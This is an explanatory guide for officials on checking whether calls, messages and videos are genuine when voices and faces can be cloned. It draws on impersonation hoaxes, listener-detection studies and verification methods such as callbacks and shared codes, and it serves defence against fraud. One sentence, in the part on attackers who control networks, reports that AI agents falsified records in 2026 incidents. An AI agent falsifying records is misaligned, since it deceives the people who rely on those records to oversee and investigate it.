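# How officials can verify messages and events when digital evidence may be AI-made

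## What officials have to verify, and why looking and listening no longer suffice

Verifying a message means establishing, before acting on it, that it comes from its apparent sender and that its content is accurate. Forged orders are an old problem, but good forgeries have become easier to make. Commercial software can copy a voice from a few minutes of recorded speech or less, and video generators can turn a single picture of a person into footage of that person talking. An official in a crisis may therefore receive a fabricated order, call, video or field report. The remaining verification methods, most of them old, don't rely on how a message looks or sounds. They include calling back on a known number, agreeing on codes in advance and sending someone to look.

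In early 2025, callers posing as Italian defence ministry staff rang some of the country's best-known business people and passed the phone to a man they introduced as the minister, Guido Crosetto. He asked for money to free kidnapped journalists, in a voice cloned with AI, according to D'Alessandro's *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (2025). He said the government could not appear in the transaction but the Bank of Italy would repay the money. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers worth almost one million euros, StratNews Global reported. "It all seemed real," he said afterwards. The families behind the drug maker Menarini and the arms maker Beretta also filed complaints, but only Moratti had paid, according to ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025).

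The callers had prepared well. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the calls appeared to come from the numbers of Crosetto's own staff, and the Italian government had brokered a real hostage swap only weeks before. A ministry official said that the callers had played a recording of the voice, so they may never have had to hold a live conversation in it.

### Three separate questions

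Moratti had to find out who was speaking, whether that person was free to speak and entitled to make the request, and whether the story was true. People tend to treat these three questions as one, because in ordinary life recognizing a voice is a good enough way to answer them all.

A call to the ministry's published number would very probably have exposed the impostor. But even if the real Crosetto had come to the phone, he could have been speaking under threat or have lost his post an hour earlier, and he would still have answered the same number in the same voice. A voice check also cannot establish whether a defence minister has the legal authority to promise the Bank of Italy's money. And a genuine minister who is speaking freely and within his authority can still pass on a false story, for example because an aide has shown him a fabricated video.

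Verifying one fact can leave others unknown. An engineer who drives to a dam and finds it intact has disproved the report of a breach, but still does not know who sent it. A valid digital signature ties an order to a cryptographic key, but it cannot show who held the key or under what pressure.

To establish whether a report is true, officials need an independent source, one that learned of the event by some means other than that report, such as a hospital that has admitted the wounded. Ten news sites that embed the same clip add no evidence beyond the clip itself.

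Any check can fail in two ways. False acceptance means treating a fake as real, as Moratti did. It can also harm a bystander. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a Maryland high-school principal who seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in an AI-generated recording. He had to go on leave, and the police had to protect his home after threats. False rejection means treating something real as a fake, as when a garrison ignores a genuine order to evacuate. Given the same information, a stricter rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. To reduce both, officials need better information.

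### Why a second channel helps, and when it does not

The usual method is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a message through a channel that the message did not arrive by and its sender did not supply. Calling the number in a suspicious email's signature meets only the first condition, because the sender supplied the number.

According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025), checking through a second channel helps because an attacker has to compromise two independent channels at the same time. The protection depends on that independence. In a made-up example, if an attacker has a one in ten chance of controlling the email and a separate one in ten chance of controlling the telephone, the chance of controlling both is one in a hundred. If both run on the same stolen handset, an attacker who controls one also controls the other, and the chance stays at one in ten.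 The second check then takes time and makes officials more confident without making them any safer.

Shared devices are the easiest overlap to spot. Shared accounts are less obvious, because a chat message and a video call under one login look like two channels, yet one stolen password gives access to both. Shared networks are the hardest to see. In many ministries, the desk telephones and email run over the same internal network, so an intruder with enough rights on it can write the message and also answer the call made to check it.

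### Four strengths of attacker

How separate the channels must be depends on how strong the attacker is. Each of the four levels of strength below includes the abilities of the levels before it.

1. Forged content only. The attacker can fabricate a voice, a video or a document and can make a false number appear on the screen, but receives nothing that people send to the real person. The Crosetto callers may have been no stronger than this. Investigators believed they had "cloned" the staff's numbers; if that meant only a false display, a call back to the same numbers would have reached the real staff. The display itself proves nothing. Recipients of test scam calls named the caller ID as a reason for believing them, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019).

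2. A real account or number. Messages now come from the genuine address, and replies go to the attacker. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation describes one way in, in the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025): the impostor talks the victim into handing over an authentication code, which lets the impostor synchronise a device with the victim's contact list.

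3. Control of the network. The attacker can read, block, reroute or alter what passes between offices, and can change the records of it. A faction that has seized the national telephone operator has this strength, and so does an intruder with administrator rights over a ministry's mail and telephone servers. Nor do stored records settle what happened, since investigators of 2026 incidents found that AI agents had falsified records, as the US congressman Casar (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI.

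4. Human helpers inside. A switchboard operator confirms the false order, or a clerk copies the list of codes. The attacker may then need no forgery at all. Even a former insider has an advantage. In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán on charges of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). Someone with that career knows whom to ring and what they expect to hear.

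Generative AI has helped the weakest of these attackers most. Forging a minister's voice used to require a gifted mimic, but far more people can attempt it now that a subscription to an AI tool is enough.

### How well people recognise cloned voices and synthetic video

Officials cannot rely on their ears alone to confirm who is speaking, because people often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service and played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners. When one clip came from the real speaker and the other from the clone, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener made that judgement in only 11% of pairs, so listeners were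 not simply answering "same" every time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips, about five seconds long on average, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

Given those two rates, an official gains little by listening. About 67 of 100 genuine calls would sound real, and so would about 39 of 100 forged ones. If a call is equally likely to be genuine or forged on all other grounds, hearing that it sounds real raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 67/(67 + 39), or 63%.

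Results from other studies vary around this one. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 British listeners labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real recordings 62% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. The study removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which probably made the real ones harder to recognise. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, covering 138 speech systems. The players did better, catching 71.2% of the fakes overall, but 61.3% of those made with commercial systems, the obvious choice for a forger. The game also revealed the right answer after every clip, and officials don't get that feedback on a phone call.

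The worst score, 37.5% correct, comes from the most realistic script. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged whether humans or AI had read the openings of scam calls. The exact number deserves little weight because the study had so few participants and used only two AI voices, neither of them a clone of a real person.

Most of these listeners were judging strangers. An official usually knows the minister's voice, at least from television, but the evidence on whether that helps is thin and mixed. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's. They tended to find the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally so, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice do seem to notice something different about its clone, though the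 ratings do not show whether they would catch a fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve earlier listening studies. In one, people heard the clone of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases. The staged scam calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) were the most similar to the Italian fraud. They involved seven pairs of relatives or friends and combined a familiar cloned voice with a trusted number on the display, and the people who took the calls found them highly persuasive.

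Gohsen and colleagues also gave 30 participants a light memory task while they listened, and accuracy did not generally suffer. That is mildly reassuring, but the task was far less demanding than a night in an operations room.

Video offers little more protection. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed an estimated 118 students silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, some real and some made by seven recent video generators. The students correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. One freely available generator made its clips from the first frame of a real video. The students called 25.2% of those clips fake, compared with 24.0% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

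Sound and longer clips would have given the students more evidence to judge by, and some studies do report better scores. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named and were right about 73% of the fakes, so participants in both studies missed more than a quarter of the fakes.

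Voice conversion now works during a live call with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports. Asking the caller to turn on the camera does not solve the problem, because video can be forged too. The same paper describes how an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video conference with forged executives in 2024 and transferred about HK$200 million in 15 payments on their orders. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a later US$3.8 million fraud in which a fake prime minister of Singapore appeared on a Zoom call.

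Officials cannot rely on automatic detectors alone, because detectors do well on the kinds of fake they were trained on and often badly on new ones. The nine that Shykula and colleagues tested scored between 44 and 70 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Retraining the best one on output from a newer generator raised its score above 93 against three commercial systems, but retraining it on output from another generator brought almost no gain on average. Most detection tools also work on a finished recording, as Barrington and colleagues point out, but the official has to decide while the caller is still on the line.

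### When real evidence passes for fake

Growing suspicion can also lead people to mistake real recordings for fakes. Müller had run the listening game with other colleagues in 2021. Between then and 2026, players' accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust genuine recordings, though part of the drop may have occurred because the newer game took its real clips from different collections.

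An incidental result from experiments by Lavan and colleagues supports the idea that people trust real voices less when the fakes around them are better. Two groups of listeners heard the same 40 human recordings. The group that heard them mixed with rather artificial AI voices labelled the human recordings as human 81% of the time, while the group that heard them mixed with good clones did so only 62% of the time. Officials in a ministry could similarly doubt real recordings the day after somebody exposes a convincing forgery.

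A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit that doubt by calling it a deepfake. Rivals can also call a leader's video appearance a deepfake, as opponents of Gabon's president did before the attempted coup of January 2019. An attacker who wants to paralyse an office can send its staff a few clumsy fakes in the minister's name. Even if nobody believes them, they may be enough to make staff hesitate over a real order.

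Treating every doubtful message as fake is therefore not a safe default. It does little harm when the message asks for a bank transfer that can wait an hour, but people can die if officials dismiss a real flood warning.

### What the FBI told officials in 2025

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April, and that many of the targets were current or former officials. It added that an impostor who took over one official's account could use it to attack that official's colleagues. Soon afterwards someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers. In December the FBI warned that the activity dated back to 2023 and that those impersonated included White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress.

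It also said that the impostor first texts the victim about a subject the victim knows well, and almost at once suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the impostor asks for an authentication code, a copy of a passport, a money transfer abroad or an introduction to an acquaintance. Some victims were told they might meet the president.

The advice hardly changed between May and December. In substance, the FBI told recipients to:

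- assume nothing about a message that claims to come from a senior official;
- find a telephone number for the supposed sender independently, and call it before responding;
- confirm a known contact's new number or new app through a platform they had already confirmed, or through a trusted source;
- open no link or attachment until they had confirmed who sent it;
- give no authentication code to anyone by email, text or messaging app;
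- agree on a secret word or phrase with their families;
- turn to their security officials or the FBI if doubt remained.

Both warnings also recommend looking for distorted hands and inaccurate shadows and listening to tone and choice of words, but they include the caveat that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. This is the weakest part of the advice, because listeners and viewers perform poorly in experiments. The instruction to call back is much stronger, because its effectiveness doesn't depend on the quality of the forgery.

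The list has gaps for a government office. It recommends a secret word only for families, although a minister's private office has at least as much use for one. It does not specify where to find the independent number, and a hurried web search may turn up one that the attacker has planted. The instructions are for individuals, although two years earlier the US National Security Agency had joined the FBI in urging organisations to plan and rehearse their responses (NSA, 2023). The advice is good against an attacker who can only forge content. It also helps against one who controls a real account, provided that the callback does not go to that account. An attacker who controls the network or has people inside could defeat most of it, and none of the listed checks would reveal that the real official, reached on the right number, was speaking under threat.

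## Calling back through a known channel

A callback means ending the contact and reaching the supposed sender through contact details already on file. The FBI recommended it to individual officials. A government office also has to decide in advance who makes the call, where the number comes from, what to ask and what to do if nobody answers.

In January 2023, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) failed to verify an emailed request by calling back. A journalist obtained the Fed's internal emails and discussed them in *How Russian Tricksters Duped the US Fed Chief* (2025), an episode of the Bloomberg podcast Disclosure. On 10 January, the assistant to the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, received an email from someone claiming to be Kyrylo Tymoshenko, deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office. He wanted to arrange a conversation between Powell and President Volodymyr Zelensky. The email included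 an exchange with the office of Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), which Fed staff took as proof that the request was genuine.

Fed staff had two weeks to check, partly because Powell caught Covid and postponed the call. Nobody at the Fed rang the Ukrainian embassy. According to the technology news site The Stack, nobody questioned the senders' addresses either, which ended in ukr.net and zelenskiy.team. On 24 January Powell spent half an hour on a video call with Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus, and talked about the likely path of interest rates. Three days later his assistant gave them contact details for the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen.

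On 8 February someone at the Treasury called the embassy and quickly learned that Zelensky had never asked for a meeting. Powell later told investigators that phoning the relevant embassy would be a "simple fix".

### The procedure

1. End the contact. The official says that the office confirms all such requests, and hangs up. Staying on the line gives the caller time to apply pressure. It is safer to make the callback from a different telephone, because on some older landlines the connection stays open until the caller hangs up too.

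2. Take the number from a directory made beforehand. Neither the message, the list of recent calls nor a quick web search is a safe source. A printed copy still works when the network is down. Staff should change an entry only after confirming the change through the old one.

3. Call the office, and not only the person. A minister's mobile may be in someone else's hands, while the minister's office usually knows whether the minister is still in post and who would have prepared the request. The Treasury did not have to reach Zelensky himself, because his embassy could answer for him. A call to the president's office in Kyiv on the morning of Powell's conversation might also have revealed that the real Tymoshenko had resigned the day before.

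4. State the request in full. The official reads out who asked for what, when and by what route, and asks the other side to find its own record of it. Vague questions can get true but useless answers. On 10 February Powell's assistant asked Lagarde's office whether its own call with Zelensky had really happened. The office confirmed a video call on 6 January, though it advised caution about anything further from Tymoshenko. The call had indeed happened, but Lagarde had been talking to the pranksters too. An answer of "we know nothing about it" also needs a follow-up, since ministers sometimes ring people without telling their staff. The official should ask the office to put the question to the minister.

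5. Have a second official listen. This person compares the answer with the written request, item by item, and can object if the first official starts to fill in gaps for the other side.

6. Log the result. The entry should give the number dialled, the time, the name and post of whoever answered, and what that person confirmed. The single word "confirmed" is dangerous, because the next office to read it will assume a more thorough check than anyone made. The log should also name the official responsible. At the Fed, the inspector general found, no single person or group had the job of verifying foreigners who asked to speak to the board.

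### When nobody answers

An unanswered call is weak evidence of whether a request is genuine. Offices close at night, lines jam in an emergency, and an attacker may flood a line with calls to block the callback. The official should work down the directory, calling first the duty officer, then the deputy, then another office that would have to know about a genuine request, such as the embassy or the ministry that would pay for it. Listing the numbers in that order beforehand prevents arguments about whom to call next.

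An official who reaches an answering machine should leave a message asking for a return call, without saying what the request is about. Anyone can call and claim to be returning a message, so the return call is as unverified as the original call. The official should treat it as a sign that someone may now be at the desk, hang up, and dial the listed number again.

While the office waits for an answer, it can take steps that it could later undo, such as fuelling buses for an evacuation or drafting a bank transfer without sending it. It should set a deadline at the start for switching to another kind of check, so that repeated calls don't hold up the decision. It should never treat an unanswered call as consent or as proof of fraud. The flood that makes a warning urgent may also have cut the dam operator's telephone line.

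### Two calls to the Polish president

Vovan and Lexus reached Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland, twice. The first call came on 13 July 2020, while he was waiting for official confirmation of his re-election. Kuznetsov posed as the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and kept him on the phone for 11 minutes with questions about the election, Ukraine and Russia. Duda wrote afterwards that he had become suspicious because the caller pronounced the name of a Polish vodka too well, but he admitted that the voice was very similar to Guterres's. In the recording he sounds surprised by the questions but still addresses the caller as "Your Excellency", according to The Times of Israel's *Russian prankster poses as UN chief, reaches Polish president* (2020).

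An employee of Poland's mission to the United Nations had approved the request for this call before it went to the President's Office, a spokesman for the security services' chief explained in Polskie Radio's *Russian prankster posing as UN Secretary General tricks Polish president* (2020). The President's Office therefore received the request from colleagues whose job was to deal with the UN. The mission was in the same city as Guterres's office, but neither report mentions anyone calling that office.

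Two government employees lost their jobs within days, according to Polskie Radio's *Two fired over hoax phone call to Polish president* (2020). Stolyarov told a Russian news site that senior officials in the Polish foreign ministry had helped set up the call and that those dismissed had nothing to do with it. Bil (2020) records the claim in *The Russian social engineering attack on the President*, but it deserves little weight, since the pranksters gain from making Polish officials distrust one another. Bil thinks the press was right to accuse both the ministry and the president's chancellery of neglect. That explanation fits the known facts better, since each could have assumed that the other had checked.

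The second call came on 15 November 2022, the night a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. Duda had spoken to NATO's secretary-general at about 10 p.m. and to US President Joe Biden shortly afterwards. Then he took a call from a man he believed to be the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In just over seven minutes, Notes from Poland (2022) reported, he told the caller that:

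- Poland might ask for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and he was not talking about Article 5, on collective defence;
- Biden did not blame Russia for the strike;
- Zelensky was certain that the missile was Russian;
- he himself did not know who had launched it and did not want a war with Russia.

He hung up after the caller said he was tired of both Biden and Zelensky. His office said the caller's unusual manner had alerted him, and that it was looking into how the man had got through.

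Duda was careful, and most of what he said matched what the governments were saying in public, but a hostile state could have used the call to find out, within hours of the explosion, how far Poland meant to go. The timing also helped the impostor, because allied leaders were calling that evening and the staff would have expected to hear from Macron. Nothing in the conversation had to be settled in those seven minutes, so the staff could have taken a message, called the French presidency on a listed number and connected the two presidents a little later. Any changes the office had made since 2020 did not stop the same two men from getting through.

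Staff can make the callback before they put either leader through, so that one president doesn't have to hang up on another during a crisis. The callback also gives less offence if both offices make it every time.

### How common hoax calls are

*Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, contains a database of hoax calls that reached national leaders and other very senior figures. It has 20 entries, from early 2003 to March 2022, and attributes 14 of them to Vovan and Lexus, one only "possibly". Radio and comedy performers made most of the other calls. Two Miami radio presenters reached Hugo Chávez of Venezuela by posing as Fidel Castro, and months later got past several Cuban officials and reached Castro by posing as Chávez.

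The database cannot show how often screening works, because it lists only successful hoaxes that became public. It also leaves out most ministers, such as the US energy secretary Rick Perry, who spent 22 minutes discussing pig manure as a source of power with a fake Ukrainian prime minister (MPR News, 2017). The entries do show that hoaxers reached leaders long before good voice clones existed. Walker attributes the lapses mainly to procedure and suggests that leaders overestimate how well they know one another because they have met mostly at summits.

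She recommends better screening, encryption keys that leaders' offices exchange, and voice recognition software. The case for screening is strong, but voice recognition has become less reliable as cloned voices have improved.

### Genuine intermediaries who pass on a false identity

In several of these cases, a real, trustworthy person passed the request to its target. In March 2022, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, spoke to a fake Ukrainian prime minister. A supposed embassy aide had first emailed a different government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence, so the ministry received it from colleagues.

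The Fed's international finance division consulted the Treasury about the proposed call, as its staff are supposed to do. According to Disclosure, nobody objected, because Lagarde had recently spoken to the same person. The Fed and the Treasury thus treated her acceptance as evidence that the caller was genuine, although the same men had deceived the ECB. The Treasury discovered the hoax only when it asked the Ukrainians instead of relying on other banks and departments.

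A more recent victim was OpenAI. Biddle (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters*, published by The Intercept on 11 November, that Vovan and Lexus posed as Rustem Umerov, head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, on a 17-minute video call with three of the company's staff. They were Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy, Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton, who handles European security. Baker and Zier had held senior posts at the US Department of Defense. The call covered OpenAI's support for Ukraine, including whether it might supply offensive capabilities.

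The fake Umerov appears to have kept his camera off throughout the call. Baker and Zier both said they had met Umerov before and were glad to speak to him again, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Staff Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. They were fooled despite having met him and having three people on the line.

Kuznetsov said the meeting was easy to arrange. Posing as Umerov, the pair contacted a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco who had been trying to build ties with OpenAI and who offered to set up a conversation. Life.ru's *Украинский чиновник помог Вовану и Лексусу разыграть руководство OpenAI* (2026) adds that preparation took several weeks and that the official was already in contact with Baker. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and its account comes from the pranksters. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to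 be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats the story from the Intercept report, so it is not an independent source. OpenAI has confirmed the hoax and says it has acted to prevent a repeat, but it did not describe how the introduction came about.

If the account is accurate, an ordinary callback might have failed here. If OpenAI had called the official in San Francisco on a known number to ask whether the meeting was genuine, the official would have said yes, believing that it was. To verify the meeting, OpenAI needed to call Umerov's own office, or ask the embassy to check with that office.

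An honest intermediary can vouch for his own identity and for what he has checked himself, so it helps to ask him, "How do you know it is Umerov?" If he replies that Umerov wrote to him, he has no better evidence than the person asking. More honest people in the chain do not help unless one of them contacts the supposed sender independently. Attackers seem to understand the value of an introduction, since the impostors in the FBI's 2025 warnings asked their victims for one.

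### Catching an impostor by what he says

On 19 September 2024, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed the office of Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to ask for a Zoom call (Kyiv Independent, *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator*, 2024). The man on the call looked and sounded like Kuleba. He asked about the coming US election and pressed Cardin on long-range missiles, demanding, "I need to know your answer" (Punchbowl News, *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*). Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake (GZERO Media, *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*).

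Cardin and Duda both detected the impostor because the caller said something out of character, but officials cannot count on that. Pranksters and propagandists want an embarrassing quotation, so they have to steer the conversation towards odd subjects. An attacker who wants troops to move or a payment to go out can make an ordinary request and hang up.

Cardin's staff could have called the State Department first. Calling a listed number for the Ukrainian foreign ministry might not have been enough, since Kuleba no longer worked there, but the embassy could have tried to reach him. Staff were instead told to look closely at the numbers and email addresses of powerful people who contact them, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). That check would have helped against the clumsy addresses in the Fed case, but it doesn't protect against a faked caller ID or a stolen account.

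In June 2025, someone impersonated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, using an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looks like an official email address but is only text that the account holder typed in. The impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails, according to the State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (2025).

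Fortune (2025) reported that a US official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Neither report explains how the recipients recognized the messages as fake, so the case doesn't prove that callbacks work. But a callback would have been easy, because a voicemail lets the recipient choose when and how to respond, and each of the five had staff who could call the State Department. A reply on Signal would have gone to the impostor.

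### How a callback can fail

The most common weakness is probably calling back on a number that the caller supplied. An attacker can supply it long before using it. The UN Secretariat reported in *Information Security Incidents* that several dignitaries had received Signal messages announcing that a senior UN official would contact them from a "personal number". The number had no connection to the UN. A recipient who saved it under the official's name would later see that name on an incoming call, and might call the number back believing that this verified the caller.

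Calling back on the same app doesn't verify a message if the sender's account has been stolen. The callback has to go to a desk telephone or to another person in the office. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence have taken over messaging accounts belonging to current and former US officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists without breaking the apps' encryption, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The recipient of a false message may see the old, genuine conversation above it.

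An attacker can also divert calls made to the correct number, either by switching on call forwarding or by persuading the telephone company to move the number to a SIM card he holds. An official who dials the listed number then reaches the impostor. As far as published accounts show, nobody called back before speaking to Vovan and Lexus, so they did not need to do this. Against a more capable attacker, the official should call two listed numbers that run through different telephone companies. A spoken code agreed beforehand gives further protection.

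Deference to rank can stop an official from calling back. Biometric Update notes that impostors use well-known names to lower the target's scepticism at the outset. A junior official who thinks a minister is on the line may fear the minister's anger more than the small chance of fraud. Even Duda, who outranked almost everyone who might have rung him, stayed polite to a caller whose questions surprised him. A rule that requires a callback every time makes the decision easier, because the official can truthfully tell any caller that the office rings everybody back.

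### Which attackers it stops, and how long it takes

The attackers in all the hoaxes described above seem to have been able only to forge content, so a callback to the supposed sender's own office would probably have stopped them.

A callback also works against an attacker who has taken over the minister's mobile number, if the official rings the office's landline instead.

Calling back gives little protection against someone who controls the telephone network or has helpers inside the office being called. A second line through another telephone company helps only if the attacker does not also control that company's network. Calling two offices that do not share staff forces an attacker to recruit helpers in both, which is harder but not impossible.

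Government offices have published almost no timings for callbacks, so any figure is an estimate. If both offices have staff on duty, a callback should take about seven to nine minutes: two to end the contact and find the number, two or three to get past a switchboard, and three or four to read out the request, get an answer and log it. If the person who answers has to find someone else, 15 to 30 minutes is more realistic, and at night or across time zones it may take hours. Lagarde's office took 15 minutes to answer the Fed's email during a working day.

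An official can shorten the wait by having a colleague call a second office at the same time. When there are more than a few simultaneous requests, the number of people and phone lines at the callback desk limits how many it can handle at once.

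## Codes agreed beforehand

A pre-shared code is a word, number or cryptographic key that the parties agreed on before the crisis. Checking it takes seconds, whereas a callback takes minutes and can fail if the attacker controls the telephone network. The official can ask for the code during the suspect call, because the parties exchanged it earlier by another route. A correct answer proves only that someone at the other end knows the code or holds the paper or device that contains it.

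### A spoken code word

The FBI's advice to agree on a secret word with one's family is still current. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, gives the same advice, and *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports it from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion.

Armies have long used codes that let two people verify each other. The U.S. Army's *FM 22-6*, a manual on guard duty, describes how a guard stops the officer who inspects the posts. The officer says "Sunshine" and the guard answers "Rainbow-Archer". A minister's office can do the same by telephone. When a caller claims to be the minister, the official asks for the minister's word, hears "walnut" and answers "harbour". The caller should give a word first, because otherwise an impostor could collect a word from everyone he rang.

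Anyone listening learns both words and can use them until the office changes them. Making the words longer doesn't prevent this. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how car thieves in the 1990s recorded the fixed code that a remote key sent and replayed it once the owner had gone. Manufacturers lengthened the code from 16 to 32 bits and advertised over four billion combinations, but the recorders still worked.

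Longer codes are harder to guess. If a computer draws one word at random from a list of 2,048, an impostor has a one in 2,048 chance of guessing it on the first try. Two words drawn this way give about 4.2 million combinations. Allowing three guesses at a single word raises the chance to about one in 683, so a wrong answer should end the call. An impostor who makes one guess at each of 50 offices, all with different words, has a 2.4% chance of getting past at least one. These odds don't apply to a word that a person chose, such as a pet's name.

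### A printed list of one-time codes

Two offices can hold identical printed lists of codes and use each code only once. For example, a minister calls an official and reads out line 14, "730926". The official finds the same digits on her copy, and both cross out the line. Someone listening in learns only a code that no longer works, and an impostor who guesses six digits at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

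Used codes have to be crossed out permanently. Anderson describes an early South African electricity meter that checked only whether a code differed from the previous one, so customers bought two cheap codes and entered them alternately for unlimited power.

A one-time code can be stolen in transit. If the minister leaves it in a voicemail or email, an attacker who controls the network can hold the message back and attach the unused code to a forged order.

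A correct code can also arrive with a false message. On 20 February 1971, an operator at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado sent American broadcasters an emergency alert instead of the weekly test. Stations kept a sealed red envelope with two code words for each day, one to start an alert and one to end it. In an account published by the Goethe-Institut, a Chicago-area broadcaster recalls opening the envelope and finding that the code word in the alert, "hatefulness", was correct.

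Staff at the warning centre then could not find the code word for ending the alert. Their six attempts to cancel it failed, and more than 40 minutes passed before stations received the word "impish", according to Blakemore in History.com. Only about 20% of the stations had followed the procedure completely, according to *Emergency Broadcast System false alarm*, an encyclopedia article. Five days later the US communications regulator suspended the code words. News agencies instead had to confirm each alert with the White House communications centre, which added about a minute. An office that issues codes for orders also needs codes for cancelling them, kept where the duty officer can find them.

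### A challenge-and-response table

In a challenge and response, one side sends a fresh question that only a holder of the shared secret can answer. The simplest version uses a printed table. In *Authentication Table*, a page from a US Army radio course, one operator says "Charlie, Xray", and the other looks up that pair of letters and replies "India".

An impostor has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing a one-letter reply, but only a 1 in 676 chance of guessing two in a row. US Army operators wait no longer than 15 seconds for a reply before issuing a new challenge, which leaves little time to work out an answer.

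An attacker who listens in learns one entry in the table per exchange. A table with an entry for every pair of letters has 26 × 26 = 676 entries. If the entries follow no pattern, an attacker who has overheard 50 of them has about a 7% chance of knowing the answer to the next random challenge, so the office has to replace the table regularly.

An impostor can also collect code entries by posing as the person who asks for them. Anderson gives the example of "identify friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. In 1944, German forces challenged British and American bombers and used the replies to track them at twice the normal radar range. Newer military systems therefore authenticate the challenge as well as the reply. On the telephone, the person who received the call should challenge first, and the caller should then challenge back.

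### A sealed authenticator

A sealed authenticator is a one-time code inside a cover that nobody can open without leaving a trace. In the American version, machines at the National Security Agency (NSA) stamp the same random letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seal them, according to a description quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons.

To use such a pair, the sender breaks his seal and puts the code in the order. The receiver checks that her seal is intact, then opens it and compares the two codes. A listener again learns only a code that both sides have already used. Sealed codes are safer than a printed list because a clerk can't secretly copy them in advance, as long as someone inspects the seals.

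### A cryptographic key on a device

*Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a method that needs only two phones with an ordinary authenticator app. Two people meet in person and scan the same secret key. Each phone then combines the key with the time to compute the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. When a minister later phones an official, the official asks for the digits and checks that they match those on her own phone. Anyone listening in hears a code that expires almost at once and can't use it to work out the next one.

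In *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, Eden proposed giving a whole family the same key. According to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), each side reads out half of the code during the call. This lets each side check the other, but each half is only three digits, so an impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Anyone who copies the key from one phone can also pose as any member of the family.

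Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that the digits show who has the phone, not who is speaking. One added that he kept copies of his keys on two devices and in a password manager. Another noted that the method fails when a genuine caller has lost his phone, as many will have in a crisis.

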